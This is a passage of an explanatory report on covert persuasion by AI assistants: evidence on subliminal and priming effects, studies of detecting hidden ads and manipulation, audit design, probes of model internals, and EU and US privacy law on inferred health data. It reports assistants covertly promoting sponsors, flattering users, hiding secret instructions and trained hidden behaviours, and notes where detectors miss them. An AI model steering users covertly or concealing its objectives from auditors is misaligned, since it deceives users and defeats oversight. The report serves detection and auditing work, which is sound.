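Assistants that speak could in principle hide words beneath their audible replies. The closest evidence comes from self-help cassettes, popular in the 1980s, that supposedly contained spoken messages too faint to hear. In 1991, Anthony Greenwald and colleagues gave 237 people cassettes of classical music with hidden messages meant to improve either memory or self-confidence. The participants listened every day for five weeks, unaware that half of the cassettes had the wrong label.

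The hidden messages improved neither memory nor self-confidence. But people who thought they had a memory cassette felt that their memory had improved, and people who thought they had a self-confidence cassette felt more confident, whichever cassette they actually had. This may explain why the cassettes sold well, since customers who believed they had worked could honestly recommend them.

Speech recorded backwards has not been shown to influence listeners either. In the 1980s, two American families sued Ozzy Osbourne, claiming that backward phrases in his songs had driven their children to suicide. The courts dismissed the cases for lack of evidence that such phrases work, and experiments repeatedly found no measurable trace of them in memory. These recordings were the same for every listener. No comparable test exists of faint speech that an assistant adapts to one listener, but adapting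 a message is unlikely to make it more persuasive if the listener can't take it in.

### Why readable text is not subliminal

A chatbot's answer stays on the screen until the reader scrolls away, so none of its words are below the threshold of perception. When people call text subliminal, they usually mean slanted framing that the reader does not notice, or priming, in which a word influences what someone does next by bringing related ideas to mind.

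In one well-established kind of priming, people who have just read "nurse" recognise "doctor" faster than people who have just read "cat". Social priming is the much stronger claim that words can also change behaviour. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) re-examines a 1996 experiment in which students rearranged scrambled sentences. Those whose sentences included words associated with old age reportedly walked more slowly afterwards. In another well-known study, people primed with the word "professor" scored 13% better on a trivia test than people primed with "soccer hooligans".

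Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, collected 70 attempts to repeat social priming experiments as exactly as possible. They counted an attempt as successful if it found a statistically significant effect in the original direction. The last column gives the average effect in standard deviations.

| Who repeated the experiment | Attempts | Successes | Average effect |
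| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teams with at least one of the original researchers | 18 | 12 | 0.40 |
| Independent teams | 52 | 0 | 0.002 |

Defenders of social priming reply that it depends on subtle conditions that outsiders may fail to recreate. They may be right, but a company trying to influence millions of strangers would have little use for an effect that only its discoverers can produce. Researchers may also prefer to repeat experiments they already doubt, so independent teams' finding of no effect may not hold for every kind of priming.

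The main evidence on the other side comes from *Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which combined 351 studies and found an average effect of 0.37, or 0.29 after one correction for journals' tendency to publish successes. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) objects that averaging selectively published studies produces a biased result. Only three of the 224 reports included in *Priming Behavior* mentioned preregistration, and the effect in preregistered studies was close to zero. About 84% of the individual results also came from words or images that participants could see, so even an accurate average would be weak evidence about influence below awareness. The independent replications are a better guide to what an assistant could achieve by scattering suggestive words through its answers.

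A 2024 Forbes column by Lance Eliot popularised the idea that generative AI could send subliminal messages. eDiscovery Today's *GenAI Could Contain Subliminal Messages* reports that Eliot listed images, video, audio and text as possible carriers but named no known case. Since then, no AI assistant appears to have been found using a strictly subliminal message on its users. The closest documented examples are the hateful pictures that people deliberately made with image generators.

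In his own demonstration, which used text, Eliot first got a balanced answer from the AI about whether to buy a car or save for a house, then told it to work in a subliminal message against the car. He used "subliminal" to describe text that sways the reader through tone, framing and word choice without stating its aim. This persuasion is covert even though the reader can see all of the text.

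## How covert persuasion can be detected

Readers usually can't see why an answer is slanted. To find out, people can ask users what they noticed, analyze the text with software, compare answers to nearly identical requests, or examine the model itself.

### What users notice

In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29. Each participant read 11 scenarios based on reported incidents, each with two possible replies from an assistant, one containing a manipulative pattern and the other answering the same request without it. Without revealing this, the interviewer asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive. The table shows how many participants recognised each of six patterns.

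| Pattern | Recognised by |
| --- | --- |
| Simulated emotional or sexual intimacy | 31 of 34 |
| Favouring particular brands | 31 of 34 |
| Posing as a qualified expert | 29 of 34 |
| Prolonging the conversation | 19 of 34 |
| Excessive flattery | 17 of 34 |
| Concealing the sources of training text | 15 of 34 |

Shi and colleagues report an overall recognition rate of 82.9%, but also that participants recognised about 7.5 of the 11 patterns on average, or 68%. The lower figure fits the rates for individual patterns better.

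Participants in the interviews were good at spotting brand promotion, whereas only 22% of those in the e-book experiment reported any bias under ordinary persuasion. But the promotion in the interviews was obvious. When a user asked which colour of light helps people sleep, the assistant added a list of night lights with prices. Unlike people who use an assistant at home, the interview participants could also compare this reply with a neutral one and had been asked about manipulation.

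Participants tended to notice replies that wasted their time, asked personal questions or claimed false credentials, but they often missed manipulation that resembled ordinary politeness. In one scenario, the assistant praised a user for stopping their medication, and one participant called the praise "heart-warming". People who rated their knowledge of AI highly were not consistently better at recognising the patterns. Users are therefore a poor safeguard against pleasant forms of persuasion, such as the encouragement that Sabour and colleagues' misleading adviser mostly used.

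### Software that looks for ads

A text classifier needs only the assistant's answer to look for covert persuasion. In *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search*, Schmidt, Zelch and colleagues (2024) collected answers from AI search engines and had a language model insert ads into some of them to test whether software would find the ads. A larger 2025 version of this collection has 44,727 answers, 13,996 of them with ads.

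In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) trained seven classifiers on the larger collection. The best one labels each word as part of a product's name, an advertiser's name, other advertising text or none of these. To imitate advertisers trying to evade detection, the researchers then had newer models write ads in unfamiliar styles, including covert ads that named the product but hid the promotion "as smoothly as possible". The table shows the share of ads that each of three classifiers found.

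| Classifier | Ads like those in training | Covert, fact-based ads by newer models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labels each word | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| Checks whether neighbouring sentences belong together | 93.8% | 62.7% |
| Looks only at which words a sentence contains | 91.4% | 43.0% |

The best classifier also raised only about 10 false alarms in 4,316 answers without ads. Heineking and colleagues expect ad blockers to run on users' own phones and computers. This favours lightweight classifiers, such as the one in the last row, but these were the easiest to evade.

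All of these ads were passages that a model added to a finished answer. The assistant that recommended vitamin tablets could promote them without an added passage by leaving out the blood test and writing less about daylight. Some researchers have proposed auctions in which advertisers bid to change the probability of each word as the model writes, which would spread the influence across the whole answer. A classifier also can't tell whether anyone paid for a recommendation, because a model can praise a product in the same words when no one has paid.

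### Software that looks for manipulation

Manipulation is harder to find than an ad because it need not mention a product. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, defined ten kinds of hidden intention, including commercial promotion, emotional pressure and false claims of consensus. They instructed small models to show these intentions in half of a set of replies and had other models judge every reply. Some judges received a description of the kind of manipulation to look for, while others looked for manipulation in general.

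| Judge | False alarms, kind described | Missed, kind described | False alarms, kind not described | Missed, kind not described |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 12% | 19% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 18% | 10% | 27% |
| o3 | 10% | 22% | 3% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15% | 7% | 66% | 2% |

Without a description, o3 missed half of the manipulative replies, while Claude Opus 4 flagged two thirds of the harmless ones. The newer GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4.1 but missed more manipulation. The best models of late 2026 may do better, but the test was easier than real use because each reply stood alone and any manipulation was overt.

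Srivastav and colleagues knew which replies were manipulative because they had requested the manipulation. Without such knowledge, even people disagree about which tactics a reply uses. While preparing an experiment for *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), two researchers separately labeled the tactics in 100 replies from a manipulative chatbot. Their agreement was between 0.35 and 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model used as a classifier agreed with them even less, scoring between 0.01 and 0.11. Smith and colleagues abandoned the classifier and had the chatbot record its chosen tactic before each reply, which is impossible with a product that someone else controls.

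The same difficulty affects benchmarks that rank models by how manipulative they are. *CogManip* (2026), for example, tests 13 models in long conversations, but an AI judge assigns the scores.

### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if manipulation is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations contain manipulation. A detector with 90% sensitivity flags 90 of them. If it also flags 5% of the other 9,900, it produces 495 false alarms. Only 90 of the 585 flags are right, or about 15%. In general:

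Share of flags that are right = (S × π) / (S × π + F × (1 − π))

Here π is the prevalence (the share of conversations with manipulation), S is the sensitivity and F is the false-alarm rate. For half of the flags to be right in this example, F would have to be about 0.9%. At GPT-5.4's error rates without a description, only about 7% of its flags would be right. If 1% of answers contained covert ads like those in the test, about four in five of the best ad classifier's flags would be right, because its false-alarm rate is so low.

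A second detector could check the flagged conversations. If it had the same accuracy and made its mistakes independently, about 77% of the conversations that both flagged would contain manipulation. But two language models may well make the same mistakes, such as treating warm encouragement as emotional pressure.

Nobody knows how common covert persuasion is in commercial assistants, so the 1% figure is only an illustration. If an operator covertly promoted a sponsor in every conversation, the prevalence would be much higher and the same detector would be far more useful.

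### Manipulative wording and changed beliefs

Shen and colleagues also object that researchers usually test manipulation detectors against labels, without measuring whether anyone changed their mind. In their study, 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. Some got an assistant with a harmful hidden incentive, such as encouraging risky investments, and others got one with a beneficial hidden incentive or no incentive. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

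The researchers then used detection prompts from four earlier projects to score the conversations. Eight of the nine measures had no significant correlation with how far participants' beliefs moved. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a significant correlation of 0.14, which explains only about 2% of the variation between people.

This is a good reason not to treat a manipulation score as a measure of harm. But as Shen and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the detectors fail to recognise manipulative wording. A guilt trip that doesn't influence its target is still an attempt at manipulation, and a company should arguably have to stop it.

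Models did better when the researchers asked them to predict each person's new belief. Predicted and actual changes had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46, so the best predictions explained about a fifth of the variation. Adding the person's profile didn't reliably help. Shen and colleagues conclude that models underestimate how easily people are swayed, but their results are mixed. Beliefs moved an average of 3.3 points towards the statement participants had rated. Without profiles, GPT-4o underestimated this shift, predicting 2.0 points, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 overestimated it, predicting 5.5 and 6.1.

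### Why one transcript rarely proves steering

Suppose the woman with the sick note sends a consumer organisation the answer that recommended the vitamin tablets. An assistant with a sponsor for these tablets might be three times as likely to give such an answer as one without. If 1% of assistants have such a sponsor, the answer raises the odds that hers does from 1:99 to 3:99, a probability of about 3%. Five such answers would raise the probability to about 71% if they were independent evidence. They may not be, because a model trained on text full of praise for the brand could produce all five without a sponsor.

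Assistants can also answer the same question differently each time. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews 117 real shopping questions, three times each. For 27% to 40% of the questions, depending on the service, some answers called a product "the best" and others didn't. If the woman had asked again, the answer might have given the tablets less space.

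A single transcript can still be conclusive if it contains direct evidence, such as a quoted instruction to promote a brand. Even then, someone would have to check that the instruction is real, because models sometimes invent the contents of their system prompts.

### Comparing matched requests

In a comparative audit, an auditor sends requests that are identical except for one detail, such as the user's profile or the presence of a sponsor, and compares the answers. For the question about staying alert in meetings, the auditor could create two accounts, one with the sick note in its memory and the other with a note of similar length about a lost parcel. The auditor asks the question many times from each account, with and without the sponsor's instruction. People or software record whether each answer recommends the tablets, how much it includes about them, which alternatives get caveats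 and whether it mentions a blood test. They should not see which account or version an answer came from, since that could bias their judgement.

The table shows invented results for the share of answers that recommend the tablets.

| Note in memory | Without sponsor | With sponsor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lost parcel | 20% | 30% |
| Sick note | 25% | 50% |

Without the sponsor, the sick note adds 5 points, which could reflect reasonable advice for a tired person. The sponsor adds 10 points for the user with the lost parcel and 25 for the user with the sick note. This 15-point difference is evidence that the assistant promotes the tablets more strongly to someone who has disclosed signs of fatigue.

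Researchers have already used parts of this design. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) gives 11 invented users three variants each, which change only their location, age or gender. *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026) examines how a user's profile affects the brands that an assistant recommends. It cites an earlier audit in which a chatbot recommended different universities and neighbourhoods depending on users' identities, while its explanations obscured the reason. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports sponsorship experiments on twelve models, with 100 trials per model in each experiment. It builds on a study in which the operator gently encouraged 23 models to recommend a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative, and most of them did.

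### How many runs an audit needs

Because answers vary, an auditor needs enough runs to tell a real difference from chance. For two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the shares of answers in the two groups that recommend the product. The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, the risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The value 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of finding a difference of this size if it exists.

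The auditor needs about 290 runs per group to detect a rise from 20% to 30%, but about 6,500 to detect a rise from 20% to 22%, because the squared difference in the denominator is 25 times smaller. With 100 runs per group, an audit can reliably detect only a rise from 20% to about 38% or more. This would catch a model that plainly follows a sponsor's instructions, but not one that mentions a brand slightly more often. A company could therefore gain from steering that most audits would miss.

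The formula assumes that the runs are independent. Its result applies only to the question tested, so thousands of runs about meetings are weak evidence of what the assistant recommends for sleep. An auditor who tests many brands needs a stricter significance level, since 40 comparisons at 5% would produce about two false findings on average.

An imperfect detector is more useful for comparing the two groups than for judging single conversations. If its error rates are the same in both groups, the false alarms largely cancel out. If it catches 90% of manipulative answers and wrongly flags 5% of the others, a real difference of 10 percentage points between the groups appears as 8.5. The auditor can then conclude that the sponsor changed the answers, without knowing which individual flags were right.

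### What comparative audits miss

Many auditors use the programming interface (API) that companies offer software developers because it is cheaper and easier to control than the public app. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent each question to both, less than a third of a second apart. On average, the app and the API had 12% of their cited websites in common for ChatGPT and 15% for Gemini. Some of this difference is presumably ordinary variation between runs. But the logged-out version of ChatGPT didn't show which model had answered, so an auditor can't assume the API behaves like the product people use.

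The researchers also used fresh, logged-out sessions, which prevent earlier chats from affecting the results but also exclude memory. An audit of tailoring needs accounts with believable histories, and even those may not include a user who would be targeted. Williams and colleagues' models manipulated only the few simulated users who were susceptible to manipulation. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test model that becomes romantically manipulative only towards users who reveal acute emotional vulnerability, so two accounts that differ only in the user's age would never trigger that behaviour.

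An audit that compares answers with and without a sponsor does not detect a bias that is the same in both groups. If training has biased a model toward one brand, it will recommend that brand with or without the sponsor. Audits also measure what an assistant writes, so they cannot show whether the answers change what people buy.

### Looking inside the model

While a language model processes text, it represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from them. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained probes to recognise whether a person in a conversation had been persuaded, which kind of appeal the persuader was using, and what personality the person had. Each probe calculates:

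p = softmax(W h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, W and b are numbers learned from labeled examples, and softmax turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1. About 100 invented conversations per category were enough to train the probe. Running a probe on existing activations takes very little computation, so an operator could apply one after every message.

The researchers measured accuracy with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. In conversations between two AI models, the persuasion probe reached an AUC of 1 just before the last message. In conversations where one person asked another to donate to charity, it was most accurate around the middle, when people usually said whether they would donate. The probe sometimes scored friendliness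 as persuasion. In one conversation, its estimate rose again at the words "Have a nice day!" after the person had clearly refused to donate.

The probe indicates whether persuasion worked, not whether it was covert, and a request for a donation is quite open. The activations came from Llama 3.2, a small model that processed the transcripts afterwards, rather than from the persuader. The study therefore doesn't show that a hidden objective can be detected in the activations of the model pursuing it, though Jaipersaud and colleagues suggest that probes could help researchers study manipulation.

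Access to a model's internals can help investigators find hidden behaviours. *AuditBench* (2026) provides models trained to behave in some hidden way and not to admit it when asked. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that an AI investigator identified 42% to 44% of the behaviours in two sets of these models without tools for altering their internal activations, and 83% to 91% when it could add a pattern associated with honesty to those activations. An earlier tool of the same kind achieved only 35% to 39%, so the benefit depends on the method.

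### Traces of a hidden instruction in the text

Some hidden instructions leave traces in a model's text, which an auditor can find without seeing the model's activations. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave seven models a secret word, told them not to reveal or hint at it, and asked for a short story. No story contained the word, but a story written with the secret "violin" described a slender stringed instrument. A second copy of the model then read two stories and chose the one written with a particular secret word. For five of the seven models, it was right 64% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

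When models were given a stricter instruction to avoid every association with the word, they left a different kind of trace. One model that had to hide "patience" wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives too fast. For most models, the reader now chose the wrong story more often than chance, and with GPT-5.4 it was right only 9% of the time. Reversing the reader's answers would recover the secret, but an auditor would have no reason to do so without knowing that the model was avoiding the word.

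Short jokes did not reveal the secret word, partly because some models told the same stock joke whatever the word was. Five-paragraph essays revealed it for only one of the five models tested. An assistant's answer to a practical question probably resembles an essay more than a story, so the method may work less well on product advice. The reader also knew which word to look for, which made it easier to find.

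Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, looked for traces of a secret intention in ordinary advice. He gave a small model, Olmo 3, a system prompt saying that it secretly wanted to harm the user but should be helpful and honest because it had no opportunity. He removed every answer that seemed harmful or unusual. He then used the base model, the version from before the training that turns a model into an assistant, to calculate how probable each remaining answer was after two descriptions. One described an assistant with this secret wish, and the other described an ordinary assistant:

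Score = Σᵢ [log P(xᵢ | secret wish) − log P(xᵢ | ordinary)]

Here xᵢ is one answer, and a higher total is stronger evidence of the secret wish. Each answer provides very little evidence, but with 30 answers combined, the AUC was 0.94. GPT-4.1 judged the same answers by reading them and scored 0.48, no better than guessing. A base model from another family, Qwen, did nearly as well as Olmo's own base model, so an auditor might not need access to the model under test.

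An auditor would still have to guess the hidden instruction well enough to describe it, and would need ordinary answers from the same model to know which scores are normal. The experiment used small models and short answers to moral dilemmas. Amram's method might work for a sponsor's instruction, but he didn't test it on one.

### The access auditors need

An outside auditor can vary the user's profile but usually can't remove the sponsor. One way around this is to buy an ad and compare the assistant's answers before and during the campaign. However, *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) notes that Google and Microsoft don't offer separate bidding for ads in AI Overviews and Copilot. Advertisers reach these through broader campaigns, so an auditor could not easily change the AI ads alone.

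With the company's cooperation, or a legal right to demand it, an auditor could examine three kinds of material. The first is everything the model received besides the user's question: the system prompt, the memory entries and any web pages or product data. Within minutes, these records could reveal an explicit instruction to persuade users. The auditor would also need earlier versions, because an operator can delete such an instruction before an inspection.

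Logs record which version of the model answered, which ads were eligible and what the system knew about the user at the time. An auditor could use them to check whether people with signs of illness received different recommendations, and how often. Logs are also the only way to study rare kinds of users whom the auditor didn't think to simulate. The European Union designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, which brings independent audits and gives researchers some access to data.

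Finally, auditors need to run the model themselves, with the sponsor's instruction removed and everything else unchanged. This would be the most direct test of OpenAI's promise that ads don't influence answers. To detect an influence from training, they would also need a version of the model from before the suspected training, and ideally the training data. Access to the model's activations would let them use probes and the tools tested on *AuditBench*.

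Logs of real conversations are the most sensitive of these materials. To check whether an assistant exploits signs of illness, an auditor would have to identify the users who revealed such signs, and so make the same inferences about their health as the assistant. Test accounts avoid this problem, but they cover only the situations the auditor has thought of.

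## Consent and data protection law for inferred preferences

In the European Union, an auditor who searches chat logs for signs of illness needs a legal justification, and so does a company whose assistant guesses that a user is ill. In the case of the woman with the sick note, the assistant inferred that she had a lasting problem with fatigue, stored the inference and used it to recommend vitamin tablets. European law treats these steps separately, so one may be lawful when another is not. Some participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues made a similar distinction, accepting that an accurate inference existed but wanting to restrict who else could use it.

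### When a guess is personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. The EU Court of Justice interpreted the term broadly in *Nowak* (2017), in which a trainee accountant wanted to see his failed exam paper. It held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. Opinions and assessments count if their content, purpose or effect links them to a person. A note in the woman's account that she probably has a lasting problem with fatigue easily meets this test, even if the guess is wrong and a baby was keeping her awake.

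The law is harder to apply when the assistant makes a guess while composing a reply and never writes it down. The GDPR defines profiling as any automated use of personal data to evaluate things such as someone's health, preferences or interests. It does not require anyone to store the result. Choosing the tablets because of her remark about mornings would therefore be profiling even if the guess existed only briefly, as numbers inside the model. Proving this afterwards would be difficult without a comparative audit.

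### Data that indirectly reveal health

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the processing of special-category data, including data on health, unless one of ten exceptions applies. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this covers sensitive facts that can only be deduced from other data. The Court of Justice of the EU largely settled the question in *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022), holding that it does. A Lithuanian law required the head of a publicly funded organisation to declare private interests, and an ethics commission published such declarations online, including the name of the person's partner. Readers could deduce the person's sexual orientation from the partner's name, although a name is not sensitive in itself.

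The Court held that publishing the name was processing sensitive data. The law firm Wiggin explains that the judges thought a narrower reading would distinguish between types of sensitive data in a way that did not fit the GDPR as a whole. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* takes the ruling to cover any personal data "liable indirectly to reveal" sensitive facts, including those about health.

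Two later rulings deal with guesses that may be wrong. Case C-252/21, *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), arose when Germany's competition authority ordered Meta to stop combining Facebook data with data from other websites without users' consent. The Court held that visits to some websites can reveal sensitive information, and that Article 9 then applies even if the information is incorrect or the company did not want it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that orders for non-prescription medicines are health data even though it is only probable that the medicines are for the buyer. A company therefore could not avoid Article 9 by arguing that its guess about the woman's fatigue might be wrong.

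Her original request for a sick note was health data even without an inference. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the Court treated a web page's mention of a colleague's injured foot and medical leave as health data, and her request is hardly different. Her later question about staying alert in meetings is a less clear case, because it doesn't indicate illness until the company links it to the stored guess.

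None of these cases involved a chatbot. Applying them literally to one would have the odd result of making nearly every conversation special-category data, because a capable model can infer something sensitive from a great many messages. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, set a narrower test in its 2021 guidelines on targeting social media users. Under that test, Article 9 applies when someone infers a sensitive fact, but not automatically when they hold data that would allow the inference. The guidelines predate C-184/20, whose wording suggests a wider test. An assistant that records "fatigue" falls within Article 9 under either test, while one that only stores a remark about mornings might not.

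Under *Meta Platforms*, if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them, the prohibition on processing sensitive data applies to the entire set if it contains even one sensitive item. This affects anyone who stores whole chat histories, because nearly all long ones would contain at least one such item.

### Legal grounds for the inference and the ad

Every use of personal data needs one of the six legal grounds in Article 6 of the GDPR. For a commercial assistant, the realistic ones are a contract with the user, the company's legitimate interests, and consent.

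A contract justifies only the data processing needed to provide the service. In *Meta Platforms*, the Court required the processing to be objectively indispensable to the main purpose of the contract, and doubted that personalised content met this standard for a social network. The assistant has to read about the woman's absences to write her note, but guessing that she has a lasting illness is not indispensable, because it can write the same note without the guess.

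To rely on legitimate interests, a company must show that it needs the data for a lawful aim and that the user's interests do not outweigh that aim. The Court accepted that advertising can be such an aim. But it held that Facebook's users could not reasonably expect personalised advertising without their consent, even though the service was free, so their interests prevailed. Someone who asks a generative AI system for help with a letter to her employer presumably expects personalised advertising even less.

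For health data, the company must also meet one of the exceptions in Article 9, which do not include contract or legitimate interests. The exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public" does not cover a private chat. Explicit consent is therefore the only plausible basis for using the woman's fatigue to choose an ad. Strictly, even drafting the sick note needs an exception, and it is debatable whether typing the request amounts to explicit consent to the assistant's use of the information in it.

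### What valid consent requires

Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. The EU Court of Justice held in *Planet49* (2019) that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent. If a setting that lets past chats influence ads is on by default, leaving it on would not be valid consent either.

In *Meta Platforms*, the Court added that a dominant company can obtain free consent, though its dominance weighs against finding that consent was free. Users must be able to refuse processing that the service does not need and still use the service. The company may offer them an equivalent version without that processing, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". It can therefore charge for an assistant without personalised ads, but consent to the free version would be hard to defend if few people could afford the paid one.

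Suppose the woman turns on a setting labeled "Use my chats to personalise ads". She has agreed to personalised ads, but the label does not mention illness, so her consent to health-based advertising is neither specific nor explicit. A valid label would have to read something like "Guess what illnesses I may have and use the guesses to choose ads". Few people would accept that, which gives companies a reason to promise not to use health data. When Meta began using conversations with its AI to choose ads in December 2025, it excluded the EU, Britain and South Korea.

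### Access, correction and objection

The woman can ask the company for a copy of her personal data, including inferences it has stored, and for the names or types of recipients. If she moves to a rival assistant, she can demand a reusable copy only of the data she provided, not of the profile the company derived from it.

Inferences are hard to correct. The Court observed in *Nowak* that a candidate cannot use the right to correction to change wrong exam answers, because the answers accurately record what he knew that day. Likewise, a note that the woman is "probably" ill is not exactly false if she turns out to be well, because it stated only a probability. She can ask the company to add the missing facts, but supplying them would reveal more about her, as correcting an assistant in conversation does.

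Objecting to direct marketing is simpler. The company has to stop the marketing and any profiling connected with it, and she doesn't have to give a reason. This right should also cover a paid recommendation inside an answer, if the company used her data to choose it for her. But she can't object unless she knows or suspects that this happened, and the recommendation for the tablets looked like ordinary advice.

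### Decisions about chatbots

Italy's data protection authority has taken the most prominent action against chatbots. In February 2023, it ordered Luka, the American company behind the companion app Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In April 2025, it fined Luka €5 million. It found that the company had not identified a legal ground for its uses of data, had given users inadequate information, and had no working age check although it claimed to exclude minors. The authority also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained its model.

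In December 2024, the same authority fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT, largely for similar failings, and OpenAI challenged the decision. Both cases began with basic omissions, so they are little help in judging a company that publishes a proper privacy notice and then infers fatigue from sick notes.

A Norwegian case about the dating app Grindr is closer to the example. In 2021, Norway's data protection authority fined Grindr 65 million kroner for sharing users' data with advertisers without valid consent. It reasoned that using Grindr strongly suggests a person's sexual orientation, so telling an advertiser that someone uses the app reveals special-category data. A click on an ad aimed at conversations about insomnia gives the advertiser a similar but weaker clue about the user's health.

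### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending many of these rules in its Digital Omnibus package. A leaked draft would have removed inferences from Article 9. According to Gibson Dunn's *EU Digital Omnibus Package*, only data that directly reveal a sensitive trait would have kept the stronger protection. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025) gave the example of a courier company that tracks its employees' work phones, notices one employee's regular lunchtime visits to a clinic and infers a health condition. Under the draft, the company could have kept that inference on record for decisions about promotions.

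The Commission dropped this change before publishing its proposal, as Brandstätter (2025) reported in *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*. Anu Talus, who chaired the EDPB, told Newman (2025) that she was "quite relieved". C-184/20 therefore remains good law, and the dispute has moved to other provisions.

One of these is the definition of personal data. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes a proposed rule under which information is not personal for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person. If an ad network received the words "probably tired" attached to a code instead of a name, and had no realistic way to find out who the woman was, the GDPR would not restrict what it did with the note. The company with her account would still be bound. The Court had already moved in this direction in September 2025, when it ruled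 that such coded data are not always personal data for everyone. But the EU's data protection supervisor warned that the Commission's wording "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (quoted in White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, announced their common position in October in the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They kept the existing definition but want clearer rules on replacing names with codes, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

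The Commission also wanted a new Article 88c to confirm that companies can use personal data to develop and operate AI on the ground of legitimate interests. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported in April 2026 that EU governments opposed Article 88c. The headline overstates their position, because they rejected only the separate article, not the principle. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the governments' October position lets companies train AI on personal data under the existing ground of legitimate interests, with a right for users to object.

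The Commission proposed an exception that would allow traces of sensitive data to remain in AI systems if the developers had tried to keep such data out. The Council of the EU's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), states that this exception should not cover sensitive data collected through prompts during use. The draft also excludes cases where the company needs the sensitive data for its purpose. If the final law keeps this wording, a company could not rely on the exception to justify recording the woman's fatigue or using it to advertise to her.

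The Commission's proposal might make access requests harder. Rijo notes that companies could refuse requests they consider abusive or charge for them. According to a European Trade Union Institute study, summarised on netzpolitik.org's topic page *Digitaler Omnibus*, the proposal would weaken employees' data rights. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work. Users of an assistant would similarly depend on access requests, because they can seldom see a stored profile any other way.

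As of December 2026, none of these changes to data law is in force. Only the part of the package that amends the EU's AI Act has become law. Rudl expects the European Parliament to adopt its position on the rest in February 2027, after which it can negotiate with the Council. The privacy organisation noyb analysed more than 1,000 proposed amendments for its *Ranking* (2026), so the final text could still be quite different.

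### California, Washington and the Federal Trade Commission

California's privacy law explicitly counts an inference as personal information if a business draws it from other personal information to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, attitudes or abilities. In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general concluded that people who request their data are entitled to these inferences, even if the business produced them itself from public facts. The business does not have to reveal its method if that is a trade secret. An inference that shapes one AI reply and creates no profile might fall outside the law's definition of personal information.

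The main difference from the EU is that a Californian business usually has to let people opt out rather than get their consent. Its customers can stop it from selling their data or sharing it for advertising based on activity across different businesses. An assistant that selects ads using its own conversations does neither, so this opt-out would not help the woman. She could use another right to limit what the business does with sensitive information such as her health data. This right applies only if the business processes the information to infer characteristics about her, as it did here. Deleting the inference may be harder, because the right to deletion covers information that the business collected from her, and the business made the inference itself.

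California's new rules on automated decisions took effect in January 2026, and businesses already using such technology have until January 2027 to comply with the main duties. People will get a notice, an explanation and in many cases a right to opt out when software replaces human judgement in a significant decision, such as one about a loan, a job or medical care. The regulation expressly excludes advertising. It would therefore cover an employer's software that rejected a job applicant because it inferred she was fatigued, but not an assistant that sold her tablets on the basis of the same inference.

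By contrast, Washington State's My Health My Data Act of 2023 defines health data to include health information that a business derives from non-health information, including by machine learning. Inferring such data counts as collecting it, and a business needs consent unless the inference is necessary to provide what the person asked for. People can also sue over violations. On these facts, the woman would have a better claim under Washington law than under California law.

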